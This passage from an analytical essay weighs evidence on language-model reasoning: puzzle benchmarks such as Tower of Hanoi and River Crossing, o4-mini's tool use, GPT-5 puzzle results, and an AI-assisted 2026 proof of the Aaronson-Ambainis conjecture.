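Lawsen also asked models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Several models nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials. This shows that they could state the algorithm, but not that they could have discovered it, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. Shojaee and colleagues exclude tools for this reason. They compare the puzzles to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to test understanding.

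A few transcripts from Khan and colleagues are more informative. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed at River Crossing with five pairs and a boat that holds three, and sometimes labeled solvable puzzles impossible. With a Python interpreter, it solved that puzzle and a much larger one with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four. Its first plan for the larger puzzle failed in its own simulation, so it found another that worked. With the same tool, GPT-4o solved the smaller puzzles but ran a faulty plan on the large one without detecting the error.

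The interpreter alone was therefore not enough, and part of o4-mini's success came from testing a plan and replacing it. DataAlchemy leaves out this kind of choice between approaches. However, the comparison uses only a handful of conversations, so it can't show how often either model would succeed.

Judging the models' failures without tools also requires considering what people can do by hand. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, treats the puzzle results as a serious blow to language models but grants that many people fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. It replies that we invented computers to do such tedious work reliably. Reliability is a reasonable demand for a useful machine, but if reasoning required it, many people who make mistakes on eight disks would not count as reasoners either.

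### Newer models on adjustable puzzles

Newer models still fail when puzzles become large enough. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. These included the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Checker Jumping, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but often fell by more than 50 percent beyond a certain size. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and gains on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others.

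Utsho and colleagues argue that a model with a real algorithm should get worse gradually, so an abrupt drop indicates brittle shortcuts. Their formula for the Tower of Hanoi contradicts this. It multiplies together the chances of getting each move right, which gives the same kind of steep decline as the calculation for DeepSeek-R1. A model that follows the correct algorithm with rare mistakes would therefore also collapse abruptly. They define the collapse threshold as the problem size at which accuracy falls fastest, but even a gradual decline has such a point.

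*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) examines GPT-5 in more detail, using 21 logic puzzles with four difficulty levels and five problems at each level. The table shows results for five of the puzzles, with the average number of tokens in parentheses.

| Puzzle | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 5/5 (1,271) | 0/5 (798) | 5/5 (7,250) | 4/5 (17,960) |
| Keen | 5/5 (2,319) | 5/5 (5,098) | 5/5 (13,840) | 0/5 (40,030) |
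| Light Up | 5/5 (1,657) | 5/5 (7,587) | 5/5 (16,346) | 0/5 (29,066) |
| Mosaic | 5/5 (1,206) | 5/5 (3,708) | 4/5 (21,926) | 0/5 (8,904) |
| Galaxies | 5/5 (8,991) | 2/5 (21,186) | 0/5 (17,833) | 0/5 (5,402) |

On hard Mosaic and Galaxies problems, GPT-5 wrote far less than on normal ones, much like the models in *The Illusion of Thinking*. On Keen and Light Up, it wrote the most on hard problems and still failed, so reduced effort is not the only cause of failure. On Solo, it oddly failed every easy problem after very short outputs but solved every normal one. Each level had only five problems, so a different prompt or a flaw in one set could change these results considerably.

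Models do better on block stacking. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded on its tasks, and that the number of reasoning tokens Gemini 3.0 Pro used grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan. The paper takes this as evidence that the model works through a serial algorithm. The token counts are consistent with that explanation, but the other main evidence comes from summaries of the model's thoughts, which may leave out or tidy up parts of what it wrote.

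To find out why a long solution fails, researchers need to separate different kinds of error. *LEAD* has models write both the move and the resulting position at each step, so that researchers can distinguish a bad move from a good move recorded incorrectly. A model that often makes the second kind of error may still understand the puzzle. All of these models had newer successors by late 2026, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are weak evidence about the best current systems.

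### What a new proof rules out

Mathematical research provides stronger evidence of success on new problems. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, published that month by The Quantum Insider, reports that the startup's research system used an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem means that a quantum computer answering a yes-or-no question about data cannot, on most random inputs, use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has certified the result, and Scott Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts have gone through and understood the proof.

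No proof of the conjecture was known, so the system can't have copied one. This rules out the strongest version of the claim that a chain of thought only reproduces solutions from its training data. The system may still have combined known techniques, each of which it had practiced many times. Mathematicians often work this way too. In the terms of the string experiments, such a proof would be a new composition of familiar operations.

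The proof is a clear counterexample to Zhao and colleagues' hypothesis if a "pattern" means a whole sequence of steps, as in their new-composition test. However, they also describe chain-of-thought reasoning more loosely, as interpolating and extrapolating from regularities in the training data. A new proof built from familiar kinds of inference fits that description, but under this looser reading the hypothesis no longer predicts that models will fail on new problems.

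The proof also doesn't show how often the system succeeds. A system that runs for days can make many attempts, and it needs only one correct proof to settle a conjecture. DataAlchemy and the puzzle studies instead measure how often a model is right. A system could therefore find a new proof and still make a mistake in the 255 moves needed to solve an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi.

No one can place the proof on the task, length and format axes either. For the task axis, researchers would need to know which of the proof's techniques appeared in the model's training data and whether they appeared together. For the length axis, they would need the lengths of the proofs and reasoning traces used in training, and for the format axis, how those problems were worded. Experts can compare the proof with the published literature, but that doesn't show what the model was trained on or how often. Zhao and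 colleagues can answer these questions for every four-letter string in DataAlchemy because they generated all the training examples.
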